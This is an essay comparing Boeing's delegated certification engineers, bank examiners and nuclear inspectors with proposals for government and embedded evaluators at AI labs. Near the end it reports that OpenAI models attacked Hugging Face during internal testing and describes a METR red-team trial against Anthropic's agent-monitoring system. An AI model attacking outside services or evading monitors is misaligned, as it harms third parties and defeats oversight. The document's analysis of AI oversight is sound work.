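### The 2016 survey

Boeing surveyed the unit in November 2016, when work on certifying the MAX was at its peak, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of the more than 520 people who answered, 39% said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", and four in five of those had perceived it more than once. 29% of respondents were worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure.

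Only about a third of the unit answered, and people who felt pressure may have been more likely to answer. But even if nobody else in the unit had felt any, those who reported it would make up about one in seven members. A bigger problem is that "pressure" could mean several things. In their comments, respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their roles as the FAA's representatives and as Boeing's technical experts, so the survey doesn't establish that managers pushed 39% of them to approve something. The 29% figure is better evidence of career pressure, because it directly concerns what respondents thought would happen if they complained.

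Boeing's chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, told the committee that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. Knowing how to report it would have helped little if many of them were afraid to do so. The two most senior managers of the MAX programme knew about the survey but told the committee's staff that they did not see undue pressure as a significant problem. After the crashes, the FAA took the possibility more seriously and sent Boeing letters of investigation about potential pressure on unit members in June 2019 and March 2020 (Claims Journal, 2020).

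### A concern that never reached the FAA

The MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. In June 2016, a Boeing test pilot had trouble keeping the plane balanced because MCAS kept activating. A member of the unit then questioned how repeated activation would affect pilots. Boeing reviewed the concern, decided there was "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments, but nobody told the FAA.

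In October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots tried to raise it. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

The engineer who raised the concern didn't take it to the FAA, and Boeing may not have needed threats to prevent this. Colleagues had given an answer, no rule required the engineer to pass the question on, and doing so would have meant bypassing people the engineer worked with every day. Other members of the unit knew that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, which the pilot considered catastrophic. They didn't tell the FAA either, because no specific rule required it.

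The international review concluded that the FAA's engineers would probably have spotted the danger if they had known the details of MCAS. They might have accepted Boeing's reassurances too, but they could at least have asked about the change Boeing made in March 2016, which gave the software more power over the plane. The FAA office overseeing Boeing learned of that change only after the Lion Air crash.

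### The 2020 reforms

The U.S. *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, which became law in December 2020, gave the FAA back some control over the unit's membership. The FAA must approve each person a company selects from January 2022 onwards (act text, GovInfo). Congress also repealed an earlier requirement that the FAA "delegate fully" to companies the functions listed in their procedures manuals (amendment notes, CustomsMobile).

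Another provision partly restores the contact that engineers had with the FAA before 2009. The FAA must assign its own safety specialists to advise the unit members who decide whether a design complies with the rules, so an engineer with doubts about a system like MCAS has a named person at the agency to talk to. The FAA must also audit each company's unit at least once every seven years.

Congress also made it illegal for supervisors at airliner manufacturers to interfere with a unit member's certification work. A supervisor who does so is personally subject to a civil penalty, according to Civic Source's *49 U.S.C. § 44742*. Interference includes undue pressure and giving members work unrelated to their certification duties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*.

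These measures deal with different weaknesses. FAA approval can keep out an unsuitable candidate but has little effect on how Boeing treats an approved engineer five years later. An adviser helps only if the engineer dares to call. The penalty should deter a manager from openly ordering an approval, but it is harder to apply to one who gives the engineer a disappointing raise six months later.

### What the 2024 panel found

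The Act also created a panel of experts to assess the arrangement. Its members, who included specialists from NASA and the FAA, worked from March 2023 to February 2024. They read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys by Boeing and its unions, and conducted more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with Boeing and FAA employees. Some of the Boeing employees said company lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The panel relied mainly on what people told it and did not estimate how often retaliation happened.

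Boeing had already separated the unit's management from the design engineers and business divisions in 2021, and in 2022 it had appointed an ombudsperson, a neutral person whom the unit's members could approach about problems at work. The panel's report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, concluded that the restructuring had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that some remained, "particularly with regards to salary and furlough ranking". A furlough is unpaid leave that a company imposes when it is short of work or money, and employees with a low ranking are among the first to be furloughed.

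Some members said their leaders had begun to treat them differently, or had changed their assignments without being asked. The panel also thought that raising safety concerns could still hold back a member's career. The incomplete reorganisation was part of the problem. Some engineers still reported to their old supervisors and had almost no contact with their new ones, despite the change "on paper".

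Boeing also let the company supervisors who influenced engineers' pay and careers take part in the annual audit of those engineers' certification work. Managers who set pay and discipline could also end up investigating safety reports from their own staff. Many employees didn't trust the company's reporting system to keep them anonymous and preferred to tell their manager, who might have reason to resent the report.

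The panel asked Boeing for figures on whether its reforms to the unit were working, but the company did not provide any. Its executives also had only a small direct incentive to care about product safety, which by the panel's calculation accounted for about 4% of their annual bonus for 2022.

### Pay and furlough as quiet retaliation

Suppose a unit member who earns $150,000 refuses to approve a part, and at the next review their manager gives them a 2% raise instead of 4%. They lose $3,000 in the first year and, with ordinary 3% raises after that, about $34,000 over ten years. If a lower ranking also raises their chance of a six-month furlough from 5% to 15%, they lose another $7,500 in expected pay.

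The total is less than a tenth of the $450,000 that the AI reviewer in the opening example stood to lose. But dismissing someone requires a reason and often attracts attention, whereas a manager can explain a smaller raise by saying that other people had a better year. The engineer may never be sure why the raise was smaller, but colleagues who suspect they know can take it into account in their next decision.

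It would be difficult to prove any one such case, but the FAA could look for a pattern. Suppose 100 members of a unit of 1,000 refused an approval last year, and their raises averaged half a percentage point less than everyone else's. If individual raises typically vary by about 1.5 points, a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. The FAA would still have to check whether the two groups did similar jobs. It would need Boeing's pay records and a reliable list of refusals, including those that engineers withdrew after talking to their manager.

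A more direct remedy would be to take decisions on pay and furloughs away from anyone responsible for a design or delivery schedule. The panel did not recommend this, but it asked Boeing to make investigations more independent of managers and to ensure that all employees could dispute suspected retaliation. It also asked Boeing and the FAA to consider removing people outside the unit, including company leaders, from the annual audits.

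### Boeing and the FAA since 2024

In September 2024, the FAA said it agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations and was tracking the completion of each, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Forty-four of the recommendations were for Boeing alone. Neither Boeing nor the FAA appears to have published a newer survey of whether unit members still fear consequences if they report pressure.

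Separately from design approval, the FAA has since let Boeing resume checking that each finished plane is safe to fly before delivery. The FAA had taken over these checks for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025, Boeing and government inspectors began alternating weeks, and in July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could do all the checks itself (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The agency said its inspectors and Boeing's had been reaching similar findings.

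This was a sensible test, because employees under strong pressure to deliver planes would presumably have approved some planes that government inspectors would have rejected. But Boeing's staff knew the FAA was making the comparison. The checks also concern individual planes, whereas MCAS was a flaw in the design, so a MAX built exactly to plan in 2018 could have passed inspection and still been dangerous.

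### What an AI lab could copy

Labs could adopt some of this without waiting for a regulator. A lab that gives its safety unit a separate reporting line should also move decisions about raises, promotions and layoffs to that line, and then ask staff who actually makes them. A unit of 20 reviewers is too small for pay statistics to be of much use, so a board committee could approve each raise and layoff instead.

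A guaranteed outside contact would also help. A lab and its evaluator could agree in writing on what reviewers may discuss, to avoid disputes like the one over Tomek Korbak's communication with METR. The limits would have to bind both sides, because the FAA panel found that agency staff sometimes asked unit members for information beyond their official duties, which put those members in an awkward position with Boeing.

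The law against interference would be much harder to copy. It applies to Boeing supervisors because the certification work legally belongs to the FAA. In most AI labs, a safety review belongs to the company, so a manager who presses a reviewer to reconsider may be doing their job.

Boeing's engineers can also point to a written legal standard and tell a manager that a part fails it. Lab reviewers mostly apply thresholds that their own company wrote and can change. But engineers who work to legal standards may keep quiet about serious concerns because no requirement has been broken, as they did in the MCAS case. If governments write standards for AI models, they should require reviewers to report serious concerns even when a model meets every rule.

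The largest difference from AI labs is that Boeing still needs the FAA's approval to sell a plane if it overrules one of its unit members. The agency can also impose substantial penalties. After a panel flew off a MAX in January 2024, the agency limited production to 38 of the planes a month, and by summer 2026 it had raised the limit only to 47. Most lab reviewers have no outside authority behind them, so leadership can reject their advice and go ahead with a release.

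A regulator with this power may still hesitate to use it. In a survey of FAA safety staff in 2019 and 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service said that outside pressure, from industry or elsewhere, interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety workforce responded, but the 2024 panel heard similar complaints. FAA managers had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the agency's oversight team and the unit members, without consulting either. FAA managers can therefore overrule an engineer who resists pressure at Boeing, and the same risk applies to government inspectors in other industries.

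Speed would be another obstacle. The FAA approved the MAX more than three years after first dividing up the certification tasks, but OpenAI's launches are often only a few months apart. An FAA adviser who took a month to answer a question would hardly delay a new airliner, but an AI lab that had to wait that long for an answer about a model might already have released it.

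## Government inspectors stationed in banks, nuclear plants and AI labs

The US government stations its own inspectors inside banks and nuclear plants. Unlike Boeing's certification engineers, these inspectors don't depend on the company they inspect for raises or promotions. But they spend years among its staff, and many could one day work for it. In late 2026, three members of Congress proposed putting government evaluators inside AI labs in a similar way.

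### Examiners inside large banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the US Treasury, supervises national banks and keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones. Teams from regional Federal Reserve Banks, such as the New York Fed, supervise the companies that own these banks. Examiners read internal reports, question managers and test how well a bank controls its risks. They then give the bank a confidential rating, and a poor rating can stop it from expanding.

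The agencies employ and pay the examiners. The OCC gets nearly all its money from fees on banks. A bank can't withhold its fee to punish a harsh examiner, but it can change regulators by switching to a state charter, which gives the OCC some reason to keep large banks content.

Both agencies generally move a large bank's lead examiner after about five years. Under a 2004 law, anyone who held the post for at least two of their last 12 months at the agency may not take pay from that bank for a year after leaving, though they may join a rival bank immediately. In 2016 the Fed extended the restriction to more of its supervisors, including the lead examiners' deputies.

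On-site examiners can still neglect serious problems. In 2010, OCC examiners learned of about 700 whistleblower complaints at Wells Fargo about how staff were meeting their sales targets. The OCC concluded in a 2017 review that its examiners had not followed up properly. By then, a scandal had broken over accounts that Wells Fargo employees had opened without customers' permission.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

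The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and extended the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Most sites have at least two inspectors, who watch the control room, observe safety tests and check repairs. The plant must give them free office space, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is on the way.

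Resident inspectors at nuclear plants are federal employees. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), like the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, but a nuclear plant can't switch regulators as a bank can. NRC policy has long limited an inspector's stay at one site to seven years, and NRC employees may not own shares in nuclear power companies.

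An inspector may leave the NRC to work for the plant's operator, but general federal law permanently forbids former officials to represent an employer before the government on specific matters they handled. While negotiating for the job, the inspector must stay out of decisions that affect the prospective employer.

Even when a company can't threaten inspectors' pay, its costs can influence what the NRC does with their findings. In 2001, NRC staff suspected that nozzles in the reactor lid at Ohio's Davis-Besse plant might be cracked, and they drafted an order to shut it down by the end of the year. The NRC instead let the plant run until February 2002. When workers then examined the lid, they found that acid had eaten through its thick steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the reactor's pressurised water. The NRC's inspector general later found that a wish to spare the operator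 financial harm had strongly influenced the delay.

### Deference at the New York Fed

After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had not done more to prevent the crisis. Beim's team interviewed about two dozen people at the New York Fed. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described a culture of deference to the banks. Supervisors depended on bankers for information and worried that a confrontation would cut it off. They were also afraid to contradict their bosses, and the search for consensus weakened their conclusions. One interviewee said they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

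Beim advised the New York Fed to hire people who would speak up, even if some turned out to be disruptive. The Fed recruited a group of specialist examiners, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with bank compliance experience. She started in late October 2011, and the Fed assigned her to Goldman Sachs.

Segarra concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Michael Silva, the Fed's senior supervisor at the bank, told her to give up the view that Goldman had no policy at all. She refused to change her finding. The Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after less than seven months in the job.

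She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in September 2014. In one, Silva described a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander as "legal but shady". Fed staff then raised the deal gently with Goldman, and one of them said afterwards that they didn't want to discourage the bank from disclosing such deals in future. Beim's interviewees had described much the same fear two years before.

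Segarra sued in 2013. A federal judge dismissed the case in April 2014, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2015. The law she relied on protects people who report a possible violation of a law or regulation, and the judge held that the Fed compliance guidance she cited was neither. The New York Fed said it had fired her solely for her performance, and it categorically rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision.

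The courts never decided why the Fed dismissed her. The recordings are good evidence of how cautiously her colleagues treated Goldman, but much weaker evidence of why she was dismissed, since a tactful examiner with the same finding might have kept the job. Silva also reasonably argued that a bank with a poor policy is different from one with no policy.

But the episode reveals a weakness in Beim's remedy. The Fed brought in a newcomer who was willing to disagree, then let managers who had to get along with Goldman judge her work. Segarra had only just arrived, so rotation wouldn't have helped her. A fixed term would have, because the Fed would have needed to state a cause for dismissing her early and might have had to defend it to someone other than her managers.

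### Does the hope of a job make inspectors lenient?

Most examiners never record their meetings, so economists have looked for capture in ratings and career histories. Federal and state examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule that neither the banks nor the examiners choose. Congress created this rotation for other reasons, but *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used it to compare the ratings that the two kinds of examiner gave the same banks between 1996 and 2011.

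Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often when it was their turn to examine them. Banks reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examination, which suggests that federal examiners were finding real problems. More banks failed where state regulators were especially lenient compared with federal ones.

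The fixed schedule makes this strong evidence, because it kept tougher examiners from ending up with worse banks. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. State agencies seemed to worry more about the local economy, and some had fewer resources. So an inspector who doesn't want a private job can still be too lenient if the agency has other reasons to want the company to do well.

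In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used a large collection of published CVs to track moves between regulatory agencies and private employers. More regulators moved to the private sector when enforcement was strict, the opposite of what would be expected if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. The finding fits what they call "regulatory schooling", in which banks hire former regulators for their knowledge of the rules, which is worth most when regulators enforce them strictly.

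That theory has its own drawback, because regulators who expect to sell their knowledge benefit from complicated rules. The study also tracked people's moves between jobs rather than individual decisions, so it can't rule out favours by a few examiners.

The careers of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law, give more direct evidence. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measured how much money the SEC recovered relative to investors' losses, whether it named the chief executive as a defendant, and whether criminal proceedings followed. Lawyers who later joined law firms that defended clients against the SEC had generally been tougher than those who stayed, although there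 were signs of softer enforcement in some parts of the sample.

A lawyer who wins hard cases against companies can be a good hire for a firm that will have to fight such cases. But the result could also mean that the best lawyers were tougher and more likely to get private-sector job offers. In that case, the hope of an offer may not have changed how anyone worked.

Rating agencies are a less encouraging comparison. Their analysts judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the companies they rate sometimes hire them. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia compared the ratings that departing analysts gave with those that other agencies gave the same companies at the same time. Before changing jobs, the analysts rated their future employers too favourably, but not the other companies they covered.

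Kempf (2020), in *The Job Rating Game*, found both effects among Moody's analysts who rated complex bonds backed by loans. Investment banks that sold such bonds tended to hire the more accurate analysts. Those analysts had rated most bonds more accurately than their colleagues, but not bonds sold by the bank that later hired them.

### Why the results conflict

The hope of a future job can encourage an inspector to do accurate and even harsh work if many employers want skilled people and can see who is skilled. It can also encourage the inspector to do favours for a particular employer with a job to offer. Kempf's results suggest that the same person can be tough on most companies and soft on a prospective employer. Studies that average across all these companies may therefore find that the prospect of private jobs does no harm.

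Secrecy can make leniency more profitable than honesty for an AI evaluator. Suppose an evaluator's reputation for finding real flaws adds $50,000 a year to what any lab would pay them. Passing one doubtful model would raise their chance of a job at its maker by 10 percentage points, and that job would pay $400,000 a year more than their next best offer, so passing the model would be worth $40,000 a year on average. If other labs were sure to find out, the evaluator would lose the $50,000 and would do better to be honest. If there were only a 50% chance of other labs finding out, the expected loss would fall to $25,000, which is less than the expected gain from passing the model.

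SEC lawyers file their cases in public courts. Rating analysts' judgements are also public, and investors eventually learn which borrowers defaulted. A verdict on an unreleased AI model may stay secret for years, which would make it harder for an evaluator's other possible employers to detect favours. Cornaggia and colleagues' result is therefore probably the better warning for AI labs, although rating agencies depend on fees from the companies they rate, and a government agency need not depend on fees from the labs it evaluates.

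### The costs of rotation, fixed terms and cooling-off periods

Rotation moves inspectors before they become too friendly with the staff they oversee, and lets a newcomer re-examine what a predecessor accepted. It also removes people who know where to look. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* cites the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless to them as none. An evaluator who moves to another lab has to learn again which engineers will answer candidly.

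Suppose the government stationed 30 evaluators across five labs, and each needed a year to become fully useful. The table shows the steady state if everyone served a full term and departures were evenly spread.

| Length of posting | New evaluators each year | In their first year | In their last six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 15 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 years | 10 | 33% | 17% |
| 5 years | 6 | 20% | 10% |
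| 7 years | 4 or 5 | 14% | 7% |

Seven-year postings, like those of nuclear inspectors, would keep most of the team of evaluators at an AI lab experienced. But a nuclear plant may run the same reactor for decades, and an AI lab can replace its best model several times a year. Evaluators' knowledge of particular models would go out of date even if they stayed, so less expertise would be lost by rotating them sooner than nuclear inspectors. Their knowledge of the lab's people and habits would last longer. Three years seems a sensible compromise, especially if the evaluators at each lab leave at different times.

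The last column matters because outgoing staff have less authority. If a lab knows that an awkward evaluator will leave in March, it can delay its answers in January and hope for a friendlier replacement. Overlapping postings would help, as would a rule that the successor inherits every unanswered question. The departure date would be hard to keep secret when everyone knows the length of the term.

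Fixed terms protect evaluators from dismissal, but evaluators still have to find their next job. Near the end of a term that can't be renewed, an evaluator has more reason to please a potential employer than the agency. If the agency can renew the term, the evaluator again depends on a manager's approval. Guaranteeing evaluators another post in the agency would ease these pressures, but only for those who want a long career in government.

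Cooling-off periods directly restrict an examiner's next job, but they make recruitment harder. A year's wait before joining the inspected company is a small burden if its rivals are hiring. It also targets the main risk, since Cornaggia and colleagues found inflated ratings only for the future employer. But a company and an examiner could tacitly agree on a job and wait out the year. A longer ban covering the whole industry would be harder to evade, but it would also deter many of the people best able to do the work.

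The narrow ban stops evaluators from joining the lab they inspect, but in a small industry they might hope to join its closest rival and could please that rival by delaying the inspected lab's releases. If evaluators often left for rivals, an agency would need to compare their verdicts with those of evaluators who stayed in government.

### The draft SAFE AI Act

The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would put government employees in AI labs, where the labs' own reviewers now work largely alone. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline on November 19, 2026, and draft text followed on December 2. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Jacobs said in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs,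 2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a proposal under which evaluators inside the companies would test models before a lab deployed them to the public or to its own staff. The evaluators would therefore also see models that a lab never released. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This would give the evaluators government backing that most lab reviewers lack.

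The draft would also let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing body in the Commerce Department, limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Evaluators might then have to check how a lab conducts its research as well as what a finished model does. They would need to understand experiments in progress, and would depend heavily on the researchers running those experiments to explain them.

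Hashim and colleagues reported that two rival bills, the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, would instead rely on independent verification organisations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with only about five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a private industry built from scratch. One agency could cover that many labs if it can hire the staff.

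Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, evaluators might not start work until July 2028. The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately. For a year and a half, the Commerce Secretary could therefore stop a release but would have no permanent evaluators inside the lab to advise when to do so.

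Congress could use the delay to settle the evaluators' terms of employment. The bank and nuclear systems suggest that the law should fix how long an evaluator may stay at one lab and which jobs they may take afterwards. It should also specify who can dismiss them early. If the agency sets these rules later, it will be competing with the labs for staff and may be tempted to make the rules weak.

### Pay and staffing at government institutes

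The UK's AI Security Institute, which opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has the most experience hiring such people. It is part of a government department and tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with labs. In 2025 it advertised research jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, including a special allowance for technical staff. This pay is generous for the British civil service, but the top figure was less than a quarter of the $800,000 to $900,000 that a 2024 estimate gave for mid-level technical staff at large labs.

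The institute has nonetheless hired people from those labs. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had worked on governance at OpenAI. Jasmine Wang left the institute for OpenAI, which dismissed her in October 2026. The institute's forerunner, a government taskforce, also recruited academics such as Yarin Gal, who kept his post at Oxford. An academic with a permanent university job needs a lab's goodwill less than someone who gave up a job to join.

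For up to two years after they leave, British civil servants may need permission to take outside jobs, and the government can impose a waiting period or forbid lobbying. The rules depend on a person's seniority and past dealings with the new employer. A researcher who has tested a lab's models for two years may be fairly junior but still know a lot that the lab's rivals would like to learn. To avoid conflicts of interest, Ian Hogarth, the investor who chaired the government's AI taskforce, agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built frontier models.

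CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The highest ordinary federal salary is just below $200,000. At that rate, the 30 evaluators in the earlier example would cost about $6 million a year in salaries, leaving about $4 million for their managers, computers and all of the center's other work. Paying them $850,000 each would cost $25.5 million.

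OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, ABC News reported. A well-funded evaluator might help the labs if it reassured the public or spared the companies from dealing with 50 separate state regulators.

American officials also move between government and labs. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic. Neither move is evidence of favouritism, but junior staff can see that a lab may be their next employer too, and a $650,000 gap in annual pay gives them a strong reason to consider moving.

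Federal law makes it a crime for officials to take part in decisions that affect their own financial interests, with exceptions for small holdings and formal waivers. A researcher with $5 million in Anthropic shares therefore couldn't simply join CAISI and test Anthropic's models. The government can let such people defer capital gains tax when they sell, if they reinvest in broad funds or government bonds. But many Anthropic employees can't sell most of their shares until spring 2027. Until then, they could test only models whose success or failure wouldn't affect Anthropic's share price, which might well rule out a close rival's models.

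### Who would be seconded, and could they go back?

An audit team needs an expert for each role on the development team, Chiodo told Krywko, because nobody can audit work they don't understand. Few people outside the labs know how to train a frontier model, so the government would probably have to borrow lab staff on secondment. In a secondment, the person's usual employer keeps their job open and often keeps paying their salary.

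The Intergovernmental Personnel Act already lets US federal agencies borrow people from universities, state governments and certain nonprofits for two years, with a possible two-year extension. Commercial companies can't lend staff under the Act, so a secondee from a lab would need another legal route. This limit makes sense, because a secondee whose lab still paid them and would decide their next promotion would be in much the same position as the lab's own reviewers. Sending them to inspect a rival would avoid that problem, but they would learn the rival's secrets and then return to their own lab.

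Universities and outside evaluation groups are better sources of inspectors, though they have fewer people with recent experience of frontier training and may also have ties to the labs. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares the idea of embedded evaluators with resident nuclear inspectors and describes how staff and money move between AI companies, charities and evaluation groups. If the government hired these people, many of their friends and former colleagues would still work at labs.

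Borrowed staff can cause political trouble even when nobody breaks a rule. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Jason Matheny, a technology adviser to President Biden, had used a little-known law to bring in staff with ties to a nonprofit funded by a major Anthropic investor. The staff then pushed for policies that Anthropic supported, and some critics called the arrangement a conflict of interest, though the staff may have believed in these policies anyway. A secondee who inspected Anthropic would face the same suspicion after every favourable verdict, so the agency would need to publish who paid each secondee and keep those with such ties away from the company.

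Few lab researchers would take a government posting if they could never return to a lab. A researcher who earned $200,000 instead of $850,000 for three years would give up about $1.95 million. If they then could not work at any lab for a year and earned $250,000 elsewhere, they would lose another $600,000. Compensating ten departing evaluators a year for that $600,000 loss would cost $6 million, or 60% of CAISI's current budget.

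A better arrangement would let evaluators return immediately to any lab they had not inspected, and to those they had inspected after a paid wait of a year or two. Labs might still turn away someone known for blocking releases. The agency could offer that person another post at the same pay, which would cost far less than matching a lab's offer. It could also ask each lab how many former evaluators it had hired and how often those evaluators had given it unfavorable findings, although with five labs and a few evaluators leaving each year, a pattern would take a long time to emerge.

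### Dependence on politicians

A government evaluator doesn't need a lab's approval to keep their job, but does need the approval of officials who may want something else from the lab. CAISI had this problem even before anyone stationed its staff inside companies. In April 2026, the government hired Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the center. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that he started on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday. Officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration.

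The Commerce Department gave Mitchell a milder account (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. It chose Chris Fall instead.

The concern behind the decision was reasonable, since a director straight from Anthropic would soon have had to judge Anthropic's models. But the government knew where Burns had worked when it hired him, and it could have made him sell any shares and stay out of decisions about his former employers. Removing him in his first week showed other lab researchers that they could leave a well-paid job for government and lose the new one almost at once. Nimitz Tech's *Weekly 04-27-2026* (2026) linked the episode to the government's wider trouble recruiting technical staff.

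Fall resigned in July after about three months, leaving the center without a permanent head (Stanciuc 2026: *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By November, the head of its parent agency was also acting as its director. The government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

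Critics feared that the White House might change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, and the pressure might not always favor the labs, since an administration might want an easy review for a company it liked and a hard one for a company it was fighting. In either case, evaluators would know which result the administration wanted and that their jobs could depend on it.

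Politicians can also weaken an evaluator by leaving it understaffed, without interfering in any verdict. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so an administration that wanted quick releases would only need to leave posts empty. If developers instead had to wait for the evaluation to finish, an understaffed agency could hold up a safe model for months, which would give labs a strong reason to want it properly funded.

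Bank examiners have more protection because the OCC and the Fed don't need Congress to approve their budgets each year. A fee on frontier labs could pay for evaluators in a similar way, as long as the law fixed the amount and no lab could choose its evaluator. Congress could also give the center's director a fixed term and require the agency to publish its findings by a set date, with only security details removed. If a report went unpublished, the evaluator who wrote it could point to the missed deadline.

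Fixed terms protect a regulator's leaders only if the government respects them. NRC commissioners serve five-year terms, and by law the president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said the president gave no cause.

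## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

While Congress was considering whether to put government evaluators in AI labs, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting in evaluators from outside organisations. These embedded evaluators remain employees of those organisations, so the lab's leadership doesn't write their performance reviews or decide their promotions. But each lab chose which organisations to admit and how much their staff could see, and Anthropic is paying at least one of the organisations directly.

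### From trials to pledges

Outside evaluators used to test a finished model remotely, usually shortly before its release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), this misses some of the worst risks. A model can do damage inside the lab long before release, and the danger depends partly on how well the lab monitors the model and responds to warnings. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, so even a perfect test of the finished model would have come too late.

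*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes a trial in March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't query the model involved or access the infrastructure data directly, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

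In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every frontier lab to give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The access would let them check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, and said Anthropic would give this access whatever other labs did. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a matching pledge on September 12, according to Mowshowitz.

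Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as including a pledge by companies to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. On that description, the accord commits the companies to less than their two chief executives promised, because a lab could partner with an evaluator without giving it a desk, a login or the chance to talk to engineers.

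### Accenture and METR at Anthropic

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on September 18. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Its staff will attack models to find flaws, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this kind of evaluation. Anthropic also acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

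Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work itself. It said in the same announcement that the money should come from a shared pool or from government, but that neither source existed yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

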